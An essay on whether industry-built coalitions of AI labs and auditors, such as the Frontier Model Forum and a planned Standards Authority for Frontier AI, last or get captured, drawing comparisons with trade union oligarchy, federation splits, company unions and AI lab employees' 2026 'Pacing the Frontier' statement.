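# Coalitions of AI labs and auditors built from the top down: whether they last and whether they are captured

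## What a top-down coalition is, and how it can fail

A top-down coalition is a body that company heads, funders or governments set up, whose members are organisations, and which has no individual membership able to vote, pay or walk out. Many trade associations and international federations have roughly this form. In artificial intelligence the founders are mostly the labs that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) and the outside organisations that test those models. The purpose they announce is usually a public one: to make powerful AI safer by agreeing on standards, sharing warnings or checking what the labs claim. Four arrangements of this kind existed or were in preparation in the autumn of 2026:

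- The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and which Amazon and Meta have since joined, is a non-profit that works on safety practices, research funding and information-sharing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is a "collaborative network" of independent organisations that test AI models, in the words of its launch page, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.
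- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported.
- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and its model, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports, is FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers.

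### Organisations that have organisations as members

A top-down coalition is one kind of meta-organisation, an organisation whose members are other organisations. Ahrne and Brunsson (2005), in *Organizations and meta-organizations*, noted that most theories of organisation assume members are individual people, and proposed a separate theory for meta-organisations. Other management scholars later applied the term to platforms and loose business ecosystems, so Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Organizations*, restated the definition. On their account, a meta-organisation is created by a decision, whereas a network forms without one. It has a name, an address, and rules for membership and decision-making, and its member organisations join and leave as they choose. Other meta-organisations form from below, as when local clubs create a federation.

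A coalition's members are organisations, and most organisations have far more money than it costs to found or join one, so coalitions are easy to start. The members' wealth also leaves the coalition's central body weak, because it depends on them for resources, especially the rich ones. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which is very little compared with what any of its six members spends on AI.

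The members are also few and unequal. Berkowitz and her co-authors put the usual number in the tens or hundreds, but Malets (2010), in the review *Göran Ahrne and Nils Brunsson*, notes that in many fields fewer than a dozen organisations could ever join, and that one large organisation's refusal can make the whole effort worthless. A union of fifty thousand can easily lose a member, but a forum of six that loses one may no longer be able to claim that it speaks for the industry.

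This makes quarrels hard to settle, for reasons that Berkowitz and colleagues give. Members can persuade only another organisation's representative, who must then persuade the people in charge. The Frontier Model Forum faces this difficulty, because its board consists of policy and responsible-AI executives from the member firms. Voting settles less than it would among individuals, because "one member, one vote" looks odd when one member is many times the size of another. The body may also lose its relevance if it expels a troublesome member. Many such bodies therefore decide by consensus or by a large majority and issue voluntary standards. *Flawed Globalization* (Ahrne and Sörbom, 2020) found this in a study of the Socialist International and four European trade union bodies. A political adviser at the European Trade Union Confederation told Ahrne and Sörbom that a national union can sanction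 a member that ignores its decisions, but that the confederation cannot do the same to a national union.

Members can also do most of the body's work without it. A lab that belongs to a safety forum already has its own testers, lawyers and policy staff, whereas a single worker cannot bargain as a union does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks the Frontier Model Forum can help with high-level principles, joint policy messages and some exchange of information, while direct agreements between two labs can include binding commitments and hands-on sharing of expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI worked together directly in 2025 on a pilot evaluation of AI models. A body and its members may therefore end up competing for the power to make decisions, because each needs enough of it to count as an organisation.

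Much of the evidence for the theory comes from single case studies, and some of those cases count against it. Roux and Lecocq, whose study of business cooperatives Berkowitz and colleagues summarise, found that a cooperative served its members' common purpose better as its central office gained powers, though the members regretted losing control. Ahrne and Sörbom count the World Association of Nuclear Operators and the International Air Transport Association among the successes, and say that success requires members with similar agendas, resources and locations. The Frontier Model Forum's members are similar in location and fairly similar in agenda, but not in resources. Ahrne and Brunsson (2019), in *The Partial Organization of International Relations*, add that bodies whose members are states are poor at coordinated action but strongly influence those members over the long run, so a body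 that never forces its members to act may still change what they consider normal.

Malets has a more basic objection. She argues that associations of individuals share many of these traits. Some have only a few dozen possible members and depend heavily on each of them, and factions inside parties and unions threaten to leave unless they get their way. This seems right, so the more important difference is that a top-down coalition lacks the rank and file that an association of individuals has.

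### The rank and file, and some neighbouring forms

The rank and file are the ordinary members of an organisation, rather than its officers and staff. In a mass-membership union they pay dues, elect the leadership, vote on contracts and can refuse to strike. A lab's employees are not the rank and file of a forum the lab belongs to. An engineer at Google who finds the Frontier Model Forum too lax can complain to a manager or resign from Google, but has no vote in the Forum and no dues to withhold.

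Federations of unions fall in between. The European Trade Union Confederation's members are organisations, which have millions of individual members of their own. Those individuals answer to their national unions rather than to the confederation.

A single company's safety board differs from a top-down coalition because the company that appoints it can dissolve it without its rivals having a say. A regulator gets its power from law, so it can bind firms that never agreed to its rules, and a firm can escape them only by leaving the market. Some self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members, get part of that power by statute. SAFA's founders have modelled it on FINRA, one such organisation, but plan to do without government oversight, so SAFA would resemble FINRA more in structure than in legal power.

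A one-off joint statement is the arrangement hardest to distinguish from a coalition. Berkowitz and colleagues list the elements an organisation decides on: membership, rules, hierarchy, monitoring and sanctions. A statement has signatories and perhaps a promise, but the signatories do nothing further together. The White House Accord is close to being only a statement, since it has signatories and promises but is voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum is a different borderline case. It calls itself a network, which Ahrne and Brunsson meant to exclude, but it planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch, and members have to make some decision together to have a common standard. What a body calls itself matters much less than whether its members have a continuing procedure for deciding things together.

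### Ways of lasting and ways of failing

A coalition can last in three senses. It can survive in name, with a website, a legal registration and a list of members. It can stay active, holding meetings, employing staff, publishing and spending money. Or it can keep doing the job it announced at the start.

A coalition can keep its name and stay active without accomplishing its task. The Socialist International, a worldwide association of socialist and social democratic parties, has kept its name since 1951 and grew from 34 representatives at its founding to 102 full members in 2012. Ahrne and Sörbom nonetheless deny that it is an acting organisation in the true sense; it gives the member parties a place to meet and support one another. It has succeeded in keeping its name and staying active, but whether it has accomplished its task depends on how much one thinks an international of socialist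 parties was supposed to do.

A coalition's work can also continue after the organization that first did it closes. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that labs and philanthropists set up in 2023. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and awarded a second round of grants that November.

Performing the stated task is the sense that matters most to the public and the hardest for outsiders to observe. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. Signing it is activity, but it doesn't establish whether one lab has ever warned another in time to be useful. Felstead remarks that very few details of the sharing mechanism are public.

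Failure takes four forms:

- Members leave, and the body goes on without them. Exit does the most harm when the one that leaves is large, or is the one whose conduct caused the worry in the first place.
- The body splits. The Second International, which brought together socialist parties from 20 countries in 1889, broke apart at the outbreak of the First World War, when several of the parties backed their own governments.
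- The body goes dormant. Nobody resigns and nobody announces an end, but the meetings stop.
- Those whom the body should restrain capture it.

Exit and splits both count as fragmentation, a loss of unity, and so does a third pattern in which overlapping pacts gather different signatories.

Capture needs a tighter definition because critics apply the word to almost any industry body they dislike. A body is captured when those it should restrain repeatedly turn its decisions away from its stated public purpose and towards their own interests. One bad decision is therefore not capture. A trade association that openly lobbies for its members is not captured either, however much harm it does, because it has no public purpose to betray. A body that fails for lack of money or expertise is merely ineffective, unless the firms it oversees kept it poor so that it would fail. If a body's decisions suit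 the industry, anyone alleging capture still has to show that the industry brought them about.

Megali's study of an online advertising body, as reported by Berkowitz and colleagues, shows why the definition has to be this precise. Digital platforms formed the body to deal with ad-blocking software, and it wrote standards and left some of the policing to its members. Google helped enforce the rules and strengthened its market position by doing so. The body also shielded its members from conflicts with outsiders, which secured its long-term survival. It was founded to solve the industry's own problem. Its conduct resembles capture, but would count as capture only if it had offered its standards as protection for the public.

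### A forum that asks nothing

In a hypothetical case, six rival companies set up a forum chartered to protect the public from dangerous products. It meets twice a year, publishes papers and charges a modest fee. No member has to change anything it does, and all six are still members after twenty years.

The forum has never done its stated job, although it looks very stable by most of the signs a journalist would check. It is still active under the same name, no member has left, and it has not split or gone dormant.

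Whether a coalition that requires nothing of its members is captured depends on why it requires nothing. It is captured if its staff drafted binding rules every few years and the companies' delegates struck them out each time. The case is harder if nobody ever proposed a rule. If the founders wrote an empty programme to prevent real restraint, and renewed it year after year, the coalition was captured from the start. If they were only idle, it is ineffective rather than captured. If the charter promised only a place to talk, there was nothing to capture. The coalition lasts equally long in all of these cases, so its lifespan doesn't show whether it is captured.

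The same forum could instead require every member to delay any product that fails a common test. If two of the six members left in the third year and the other four kept to the rule, the forum would have fragmented, but nobody would have captured it. Whether a coalition lasts is therefore independent of whether it is captured.

Capture may even help a coalition last. A company stays in a forum while the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens. Capture reduces the burdens, and the benefit, which is mostly reputation, remains as long as outsiders don't notice. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that "smokescreen effects", by which members hide harmful conduct behind a common body, would explain why firms join such bodies so readily, though they add that few studies have examined this. Berkowitz goes further in *A Society of Meta-Organizations*, arguing that these bodies dilute responsibility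 until accountability is nearly impossible. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the SAFA plan, Li Jia reports a similar doubt from a person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. This is one anonymous opinion, reported secondhand, but the source had first-hand experience of such a body.

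The nearest real case to the imaginary forum is again the Socialist International. Several attempts to bring the socialist parties together after the Second World War failed because the parties thought the proposed central control was too strong. The version that succeeded had a constitution under which decisions were not binding. It was also tolerant about membership. In 2011, the news that the party of Egypt's President Mubarak was a member embarrassed many of the other parties. The case shows that a body can start and keep its members more easily if it asks little of them. It is not an example of capture, because its founders never meant it to restrain the member parties.

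Meta fits the same pattern. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. Still, nuclear operators and airlines have kept demanding bodies together for decades, so a body can last even if it asks a lot of its members.

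Two claims about top-down coalitions in AI need testing against this background. The first is that they fragment because they have no rank and file. On this view, nobody inside has a personal stake in holding the coalition together, a few executives can withdraw a member in an afternoon, and there is no dues-paying base to carry on afterward. The second is that the lack of a rank and file also leaves them open to capture, because no one with a vote wants the stated purpose more than the members' convenience, and no one can remove officers who give in.

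The claims are in tension, because a body that gives in to its members gives them less reason to leave. The Second International also gives reason to doubt the first claim. Its member parties had a rank and file, yet Ahrne and Sörbom attribute its breakup to the national interests those parties served at home.

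## Oligarchy and rank-and-file control in trade unions

The two claims about a missing rank and file both assume that ordinary members hold an organisation together and keep its leaders to its purpose. Trade unions are a natural test of this assumption, because scholars have argued for more than a century about how much control union members have over their leaders.

### Michels and the iron law

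The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that organisations come to be ruled by a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his conclusion: "Who says organization says oligarchy." His main case was the Social Democratic Party of Germany, the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. He had been active in it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was committed to equality among its members, so if a few leaders controlled even this party, other organisations were unlikely to avoid the same outcome.

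Michels's first premise in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book, is that large groups must choose delegates, because ten thousand people cannot meet regularly in one place, hear one speaker or look into every dispute themselves. Early unions tried to control these delegates closely. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the vote to take office, and could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Some English unions picked delegates by rotation or by lot. Such methods work only while the job is simple enough for anyone to do.

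The second premise is that delegation gives leaders skills and information that the members lack. Officials learn law, bookkeeping and public speaking. Committees settle the important questions in private and give the members only summary reports, until the members' control over the leaders becomes "purely fictitious". Michels gave the example of a school that the German socialists opened in Berlin in 1906 to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 got a post in it directly after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. This training widened the gap between the students and the movement's other members.

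Third, leaders come to put the organisation's survival before its aims. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the ruling cliques of the labour parties have an interest in keeping the organisation itself alive and growing. An official whose salary and standing come from the party has good reason to avoid a general strike that might empty its treasury or provoke the state into banning it. He may sincerely believe he is protecting the cause by avoiding the strike.

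The first premise is hard to dispute. The other two describe pressures whose strength may vary between organisations, so Jacobin's critic accepts a tendency towards rule by professional officials rather than a law. Michels himself noted that the anarchists, who disliked fixed organisation of any kind, had no regular leaders, but he claimed that an organisation strong enough to win would need them.

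Much of this does not apply to a forum of AI labs. Six delegates can meet and decide things together, and each member employs enough experts to check what the forum's staff tell it. The forum also cannot slide from democracy into oligarchy, because a few executives run it from the start. The premise about survival applies better. The staff keep their jobs only as long as the members keep funding the forum, so they have a reason not to press any member too hard.

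### Members who could vote their leaders out

The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, a former union of American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two standing parties, the Progressives and the Independents, competed in its elections for decades and regularly unseated each other's officers. In most American unions of the time, one group held the national offices more or less permanently, and a member who opposed it could lose his career in the union.

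Lipset and his co-authors traced the difference to the printers' work and social life. Printing was skilled and well paid, so a defeated officer could return to it without losing much income or status and had less reason to cling to power. Many printers also worked at night and spent their free time together, in clubs and sports leagues that the union's leaders did not run. An opposition could recruit there, and its future candidates could practise speaking and organising without permission. The opposition could also hold office in large local branches, which had a good deal of independence, while it was out of power nationally.

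The printers still needed delegates, so the study does not challenge Michels's first premise. It shows that delegation need not give leaders a monopoly of skill and information if members can get both elsewhere, and that leaders cling to office less when they have little to lose by leaving it. Lipset and his co-authors recognised that these conditions are rare and did not expect many unions to copy the printers. But in *Left Out* (2003), Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin found that many American industrial unions of the 1930s and 1940s had been fairly democratic, especially those that Communists led, so union democracy was not confined to the printing trade.

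Two-party democracy kept the officers of the printers' union accountable to its members, but it could not stop the trade from disappearing. Computers took over typesetting, membership collapsed, and in the 1980s the union merged into the Communications Workers of America.

The United Auto Workers (UAW) had the opposite history. A single group, the Administration Caucus, controlled it for more than seventy years, as ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization* recounts. In 2020 the union settled a wide-ranging criminal complaint with the US Department of Justice, which led to a referendum in which 64 percent of voters chose to elect the top officers directly. The members then voted out the caucus and won a strike against the three big American carmakers. Seventy years of one-party rule is good evidence for Michels, but it ended quickly once the members had a usable vote, which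 they got because a government department had intervened. A rank and file can evidently go decades without control and still matter a great deal once someone gives it a way to act.

### Revival from headquarters

Michels's theory suggests that renewal, if it came at all, would come from below and that headquarters would resist it. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) asked why some American unions had taken up radical tactics when most sociologists regarded them as textbook cases of the iron law. Voss (2013) later summarised the study in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*. Voss and Sherman studied fourteen local unions in northern California, affiliated with three national unions that were then promoting aggressive recruitment, and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. They compared how each local divided its staff between recruiting new members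 and administering existing contracts, what it taught its members, and whether it used tactics such as public campaigns against a company or alliances with community groups.

About a third of the locals had changed thoroughly. In the rest, staff feared for their power or their jobs, and many members also preferred the old arrangement, in which the union handled their grievances and did not ask them to risk arrest at a protest. Three things came together wherever a local did change:

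- A crisis brought in new leaders, either through a local election or because the national union stepped in.
- At least half of the staff came from outside the rank and file, nearly all of them with experience in other social movements.
- The national union sent trained organisers and money. In some cases it put the local under trusteeship, which means that it took control from the local's officers and installed its own people.

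Michels expected union leaders to give up the cause for a quiet life, but in this case the national leaders overruled elected local officers to revive it. Ordinary members, whom Michels saw as the victims of oligarchy, were among those defending the status quo. It would be unfair to say they had betrayed the union's purpose, since handling grievances is part of it. Still, giving members more control can conflict with getting a union to organise non-union workers.

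The evidence is thin in places. Voss and Sherman studied only fourteen locals in one region, interviewed organisers and officials rather than ordinary members, and measured how a local used its resources, not how democratic it was. A local under trusteeship may recruit vigorously while its members have less say than before. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) builds on the Californian study but treats democracy and militancy as the way to a lasting revival, and warns that entrenched leaders tend to oppose it. The paper draws on its authors' own experience and a review of earlier efforts, so its model is more a proposal than a test, though the UAW fits it well.

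The historian Jonathan Zeitlin argued in 1989 that British labour historians had distinguished far too sharply between officials and rank and file. Many officials had been militants on the shop floor a few years earlier, and many members were more cautious than the people they elected. The evidence from the Californian locals supports at least the second point.

A coalition of labs has no equivalent of a national union above it. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, has no parent body that could suspend its board and appoint people who care more about its mission. Only a government could do something similar, as the Justice Department did with the UAW.

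### Willingness to act and willingness to pay

Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal argued in "Two Logics of Collective Action" (1980) that unions and business associations differ in kind, not just in their members. The essay is still the standard statement of the contrast. Union research would be of limited use here if the two differed only in their members.

Offe and Wiesenthal's "Two Logics of Collective Action" starts from what firms and workers each have before they organise. A firm has already combined money, machines and many people's labour under one command. Workers come to the labour market one at a time, and they cannot merge their labour as two companies can merge their capital. Firms can therefore pursue their interests in three ways: through the firm itself, through informal cooperation with other firms, and through a formal association. Workers have only the association, so it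 has to do much more for them.

Workers' interests are also harder to define than a firm's. A firm can express most of what it wants as profit, so managers can tell fairly easily whether a policy helps. Workers want higher pay, but also safe jobs, health, free time and decent treatment, and these wishes conflict within a workforce and even within one person. A union has to find out through argument what its members want most. It must also persuade them to see themselves as a group, because a worker who considers only his own gains and losses would usually let others strike.

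From this Offe and Wiesenthal derived two kinds of power. A union's power is its members' willingness to act. If they won't strike when called on, the union has nothing to bargain with, however much money it has. A business association needs only its members' willingness to pay. Its leverage comes from each firm's ability to cut investment or move a factory, which governments worry about whether or not the association mentions it. Growth therefore affects the two differently. A union that grows gains potential strikers, but it also takes in more varied interests and needs more officials to manage them, so beyond some size it may become weaker.

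They also described a temptation missing from Michels's account. Getting members to act is tiring and risky, so union leaders look for outside guarantees, such as legal recognition or seats on public bodies, that let the union survive whether or not its members would strike. The union is then safe until the state withdraws those guarantees, by which time the members may have lost the habit of acting.

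On this account a coalition of labs is a business association, and fees are enough to sustain it if it only lobbies or pays for research. If it promises to restrain its members, however, each lab would have to make sacrifices, such as holding back a finished model or letting outsiders inspect it. A safety coalition therefore needs its members to be willing to act, as a union does, but its structure is designed for collecting money. A lab also has influence over governments without the coalition, so it gives up little by leaving.

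Wolfgang Streeck disagreed with much of this in *Social Institutions and Economic Performance* (1992). He argued that firms compete for customers and cannot all agree on the prices at which they trade with each other, so business interests may be harder to unite than workers' interests. West German business was divided among far more associations than labour was. The two positions are compatible if influence and unity are treated separately. Offe and Wiesenthal seem right that business needs its associations less, and Streeck seems right that it has more trouble keeping them together. Both points count against a coalition whose members compete to build the same product.

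### The American federation that split and partly reunited

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is a meta-organisation whose member unions have millions of dues-paying workers. Its recent history is a good test of whether a rank and file keeps a federation together.

The trouble began with an earlier attempt at reform in 1995, when John Sweeney won the presidency of the federation by promising to reverse the decline in union membership. New Politics' *What Is Union Democracy?* calls this a "palace revolt", a change at the top that led to cautious, repetitive campaigns and a million fewer union members. The critic is hostile, but few in the movement denied the decline. *Change to Win* (2006), an analysis drawing on two surveys of national unions, says that by 2005 union leaders agreed that something had to change but disagreed about what.

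The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), under its president Andy Stern, wanted the federation to spend much more on recruitment and to merge its many small unions into a few large ones, each covering an industry. The Teamsters wanted it to refund half the dues of unions that spent the money on recruiting. Sweeney's supporters thought these plans would leave too little money for the federation's political work, and the smaller unions did not want to be merged. The dissidents were in effect asking for a stronger central body, which the member unions could refuse.

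When they did not get it, the SEIU and the Teamsters walked out of the federation's 2005 convention in Chicago and took several other unions with them, according to People's World's *After almost 20 years of division, Service Employees rejoin AFL-CIO*. Seven unions made up the new federation, Change to Win.

Aleks (2015), in *Estimating the Effect of "Change to Win" on Union Organizing*, tested whether the unions that left the AFL-CIO to organise more successfully did so under the new federation. She used ten years of records from the two federal boards that oversee union elections to compare how the breakaway unions' results and the AFL-CIO's changed after 2005. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups alike, such as a recession. She found no statistically significant difference between the groups' changes in election wins or in the number or share of workers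 organised.

Her result does not rule out a small effect, and election records miss workers whose employers agreed to recognise a union without an election, a route unions were increasingly using. But a large gain in recruitment should have left some trace in a decade of elections. The founders split the movement mainly to recruit more workers, and the split seems to have done very little to achieve that.

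The breakaway unions then split up. UNITE HERE, which represented hotel and textile workers, broke up in 2009; one part joined the SEIU and the rest returned to the AFL-CIO. The Laborers rejoined the AFL-CIO in 2010, and the United Food and Commercial Workers did so in 2013. People's World wrote that Change to Win "later atrophied".

The SEIU rejoined the AFL-CIO in January 2025. AP's *Service workers union rejoins AFL-CIO after 20 years* reports that the executive boards of the union and the federation each approved the move unanimously, and that the SEIU's roughly two million workers brought the federation to nearly 15 million. Writing less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Boak (2025) reports in *Service workers SEIU union rejoins AFL-CIO after 20 years* that the union hoped a united movement could better overcome legal obstacles to organising. In the announcement,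 *AFL-CIO and SEIU Reaffirm Commitment to Worker Power with Historic Re-Affiliation* (Ireland, 2025), the federation's president, Liz Shuler, spoke of employers who wanted to see workers divided. The Teamsters, who had helped lead the walkout, did not join in welcoming the SEIU back.

If coalitions fragment because they lack a rank and file, we should expect sudden exits decided by a few leaders. The AFL-CIO had such an exit despite the millions of workers in its member unions, and two boards decided on the SEIU's return. A home-care worker in the SEIU had about as much say over either event as an engineer at Google has over the Frontier Model Forum. So a rank and file inside the member organisations does not keep those organisations together. A shared outside threat did more, though the SEIU still took twenty years to return.

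The AFL-CIO survived the split, and its size and age probably helped. Its remaining members still wanted a national voice in politics, and several of the unions that left found they wanted one too. A six-member forum has much less to sustain it through a split.

### Company unions, and the delegates who changed sides

Employers have also set up and paid for workers' organisations, known as company unions, so that their workers can be represented without an independent union. Among workers' organisations, these are the closest parallel to an industry-run safety body, because in both cases the party that needs restraining designs the controls on itself.

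The best-known American example of a company-run alternative to a union is the plan that William Lyon Mackenzie King drew up in 1915 for Colorado miners. In April 1914, militiamen and company guards had attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about twenty people died, many of them women and children. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family controlled the main mining company, Colorado Fuel and Iron, hired King, a labour expert who later became prime minister of Canada, to find an alternative to the miners' union. Under King's plan, workers in each camp elected representatives, who sat with managers on joint committees about safety, housing and grievances. The company paid the costs and kept the final decision on almost everything important, especially wages. The representatives had no strike fund and no outside organisation to support them.

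In *Representation and Rebellion* (2010), Jonathan Rees traced the plan through the company's archives. Workers won real improvements in their living conditions through it, but they also learned how little it could give them. The miners struck several times while it was in force, and in 1933 they replaced it with the United Mine Workers. By the definition of capture used here, the plan was captured from the start, because its stated purpose was to represent the workers but the employer had set it up so that they could never overrule him.

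Other companies copied Rockefeller, and by the late 1920s such plans covered well over a million workers. Many more appeared after 1933, when a new federal law gave workers the right to organise and employers hurried to offer a safe substitute. Congress ended this with the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act), which forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere with its running or fund it. Senator Robert Wagner reasoned that nobody can bargain through an organisation that the other side controls. The economist Bruce Kaufman later argued that the ban was too broad, because many of the older plans had given workers a real hearing and critics judged them all by the hasty imitations of the 1930s. He may be right about grievances, but on wages even a well-run plan depended on the company's goodwill.

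In 1933 United States Steel, the largest steel producer, introduced representation plans with elected delegates in its mills to keep unions out. According to Irving Bernstein's *Turbulent Years* (1970), delegates took wage demands to their local managers and discovered that those managers had no power over wages. Delegates from different mills then began to meet and to ask for talks with the whole company, which the plans had not provided for.

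In June 1936 a new group of industrial unions, which soon became the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), set up the Steel Workers Organizing Committee. Its organisers courted the delegates in U.S. Steel's company unions rather than denouncing them as company men. That November the company offered a pay rise tied to the cost of living and asked the delegates to sign for it, but some refused. Many of the delegates were by then working for the new union. In March 1937 U.S. Steel, which had fought unions for decades, recognised the committee as the representative of its members.

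So a captured body broke free of its founder's control, led by people the founder had allowed into office. Elections partly explain this. Delegates had to stand for re-election in their departments, and one who repeatedly won nothing from management was likely to lose his seat. The plan was meant to give the appearance of representation, but that required real votes, which gave delegates a reason to press management. They could also turn to the Organizing Committee, which had experienced staff and money, much of it from the miners' union.

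The delegates did not bring this about alone. President Roosevelt had just won re-election by a landslide, steel orders were recovering, and a strike would have been expensive. The final agreement came out of private talks between the company's chairman, Myron Taylor, and John L. Lewis, the head of the miners' union. Several smaller steel companies with representation plans, including Bethlehem and Republic, refused to follow. They defeated a bloody strike in the summer of 1937 and held out until the early 1940s, by which time the labour board and the courts were enforcing the Wagner Act. Where a company was determined to resist, workers therefore needed the law as well as elected delegates to escape company control.

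Lewis appointed the leaders of the Steel Workers Organizing Committee, and it did not become a union with elected national officers until 1942. A body built from the top down can therefore acquire a rank and file later, if somebody wants it to.

By contrast, companies choose the delegates to a coalition of labs and can recall them. Nobody below the delegates votes, so a delegate who brings back nothing for the public does not lose a seat. If the coalition is captured, nobody in it can do as the mill hand could and tell his delegate to try harder or make way for someone else. This is the best support union history gives for the view that a missing rank and file leaves a body open to capture, but it supports a narrower claim. A rank and file did not stop the steel plans from being captured, but it gave them a way out.

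### Who could play this part in AI

The labs' own employees are the most plausible candidates. They know what their companies are doing, the best of them are hard to replace, and some are already organising across company lines. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later rather than for a pause, arguing that companies are close to automating AI research and that slowing down alone is too risky for any company or country.

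A copy of the list from the day of publication, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows who signed:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |
| Total | 1,134 |

Three-quarters of the signatories came from two companies. Of the total, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. A day later the number had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison, a programmer and blogger, later gave it as 1,324.

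The statement's signatories are an odd rank and file because they include company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did four of his co-founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and senior managers at Google, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then endorsed the text in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

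The signatories addressed their statement to Washington and demanded nothing of the companies they work for. None of this makes them insincere, but most union members would see a petition that the directors had signed and the company had helped to draft as something from the Rockefeller plan. A kinder and probably better interpretation is that employees and executives agree about the main obstacle. If that obstacle is that no lab will slow down alone, an engineer gains little by demanding that her own lab do so. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in his comment that slowing down would not work unless everyone did it.

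The seventy signatories who left comments agree on much less than their signatures suggest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary industry commitments and wants binding regulation now. Micah Carroll of OpenAI can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban on AI development, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

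They are divided about other countries as well. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to accept China's offers to cooperate. A few comments are directly about capture. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture and distrusts governments with this technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

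This resembles the problem Offe and Wiesenthal described. A union turns disagreements like these into a common position through meetings and votes, and members who lose the vote are still expected to strike. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have no procedure for doing that. They agreed once, on a text about having options, which was kept short because a longer one would have lost signatures. Jeff Klingner of Google gave the best argument for signing anyway, that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab can see that people at the other labs want it too. Union organisers also begin by showing workers that others want the same thing.

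The signatories can speak publicly, advise their managers and resign, but signing gave them no vote in any coalition of labs. American labour law mainly protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions, and it excludes supervisors, so it is unclear whether it would protect a strike over the speed of AI research. Speaking out has also been risky. In 2024 a group of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported, and six of them withheld their names.

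Employees have changed their companies' decisions when they were prepared to do more than sign a letter. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Some of them resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. More recently, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against government pressure on AI companies over military uses. Its writers thought officials were playing the companies off against each other, and they wanted the letter to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That letter is closer to union practice than "Pacing the Frontier", because its signatories were trying to stop their own employers from undercutting a rival that had refused to give way.

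In the most powerful collective action by lab employees so far, OpenAI's staff restored a chief executive whom the board responsible for overseeing him had removed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and he came back, and within days he returned with a largely new board. Many of the employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

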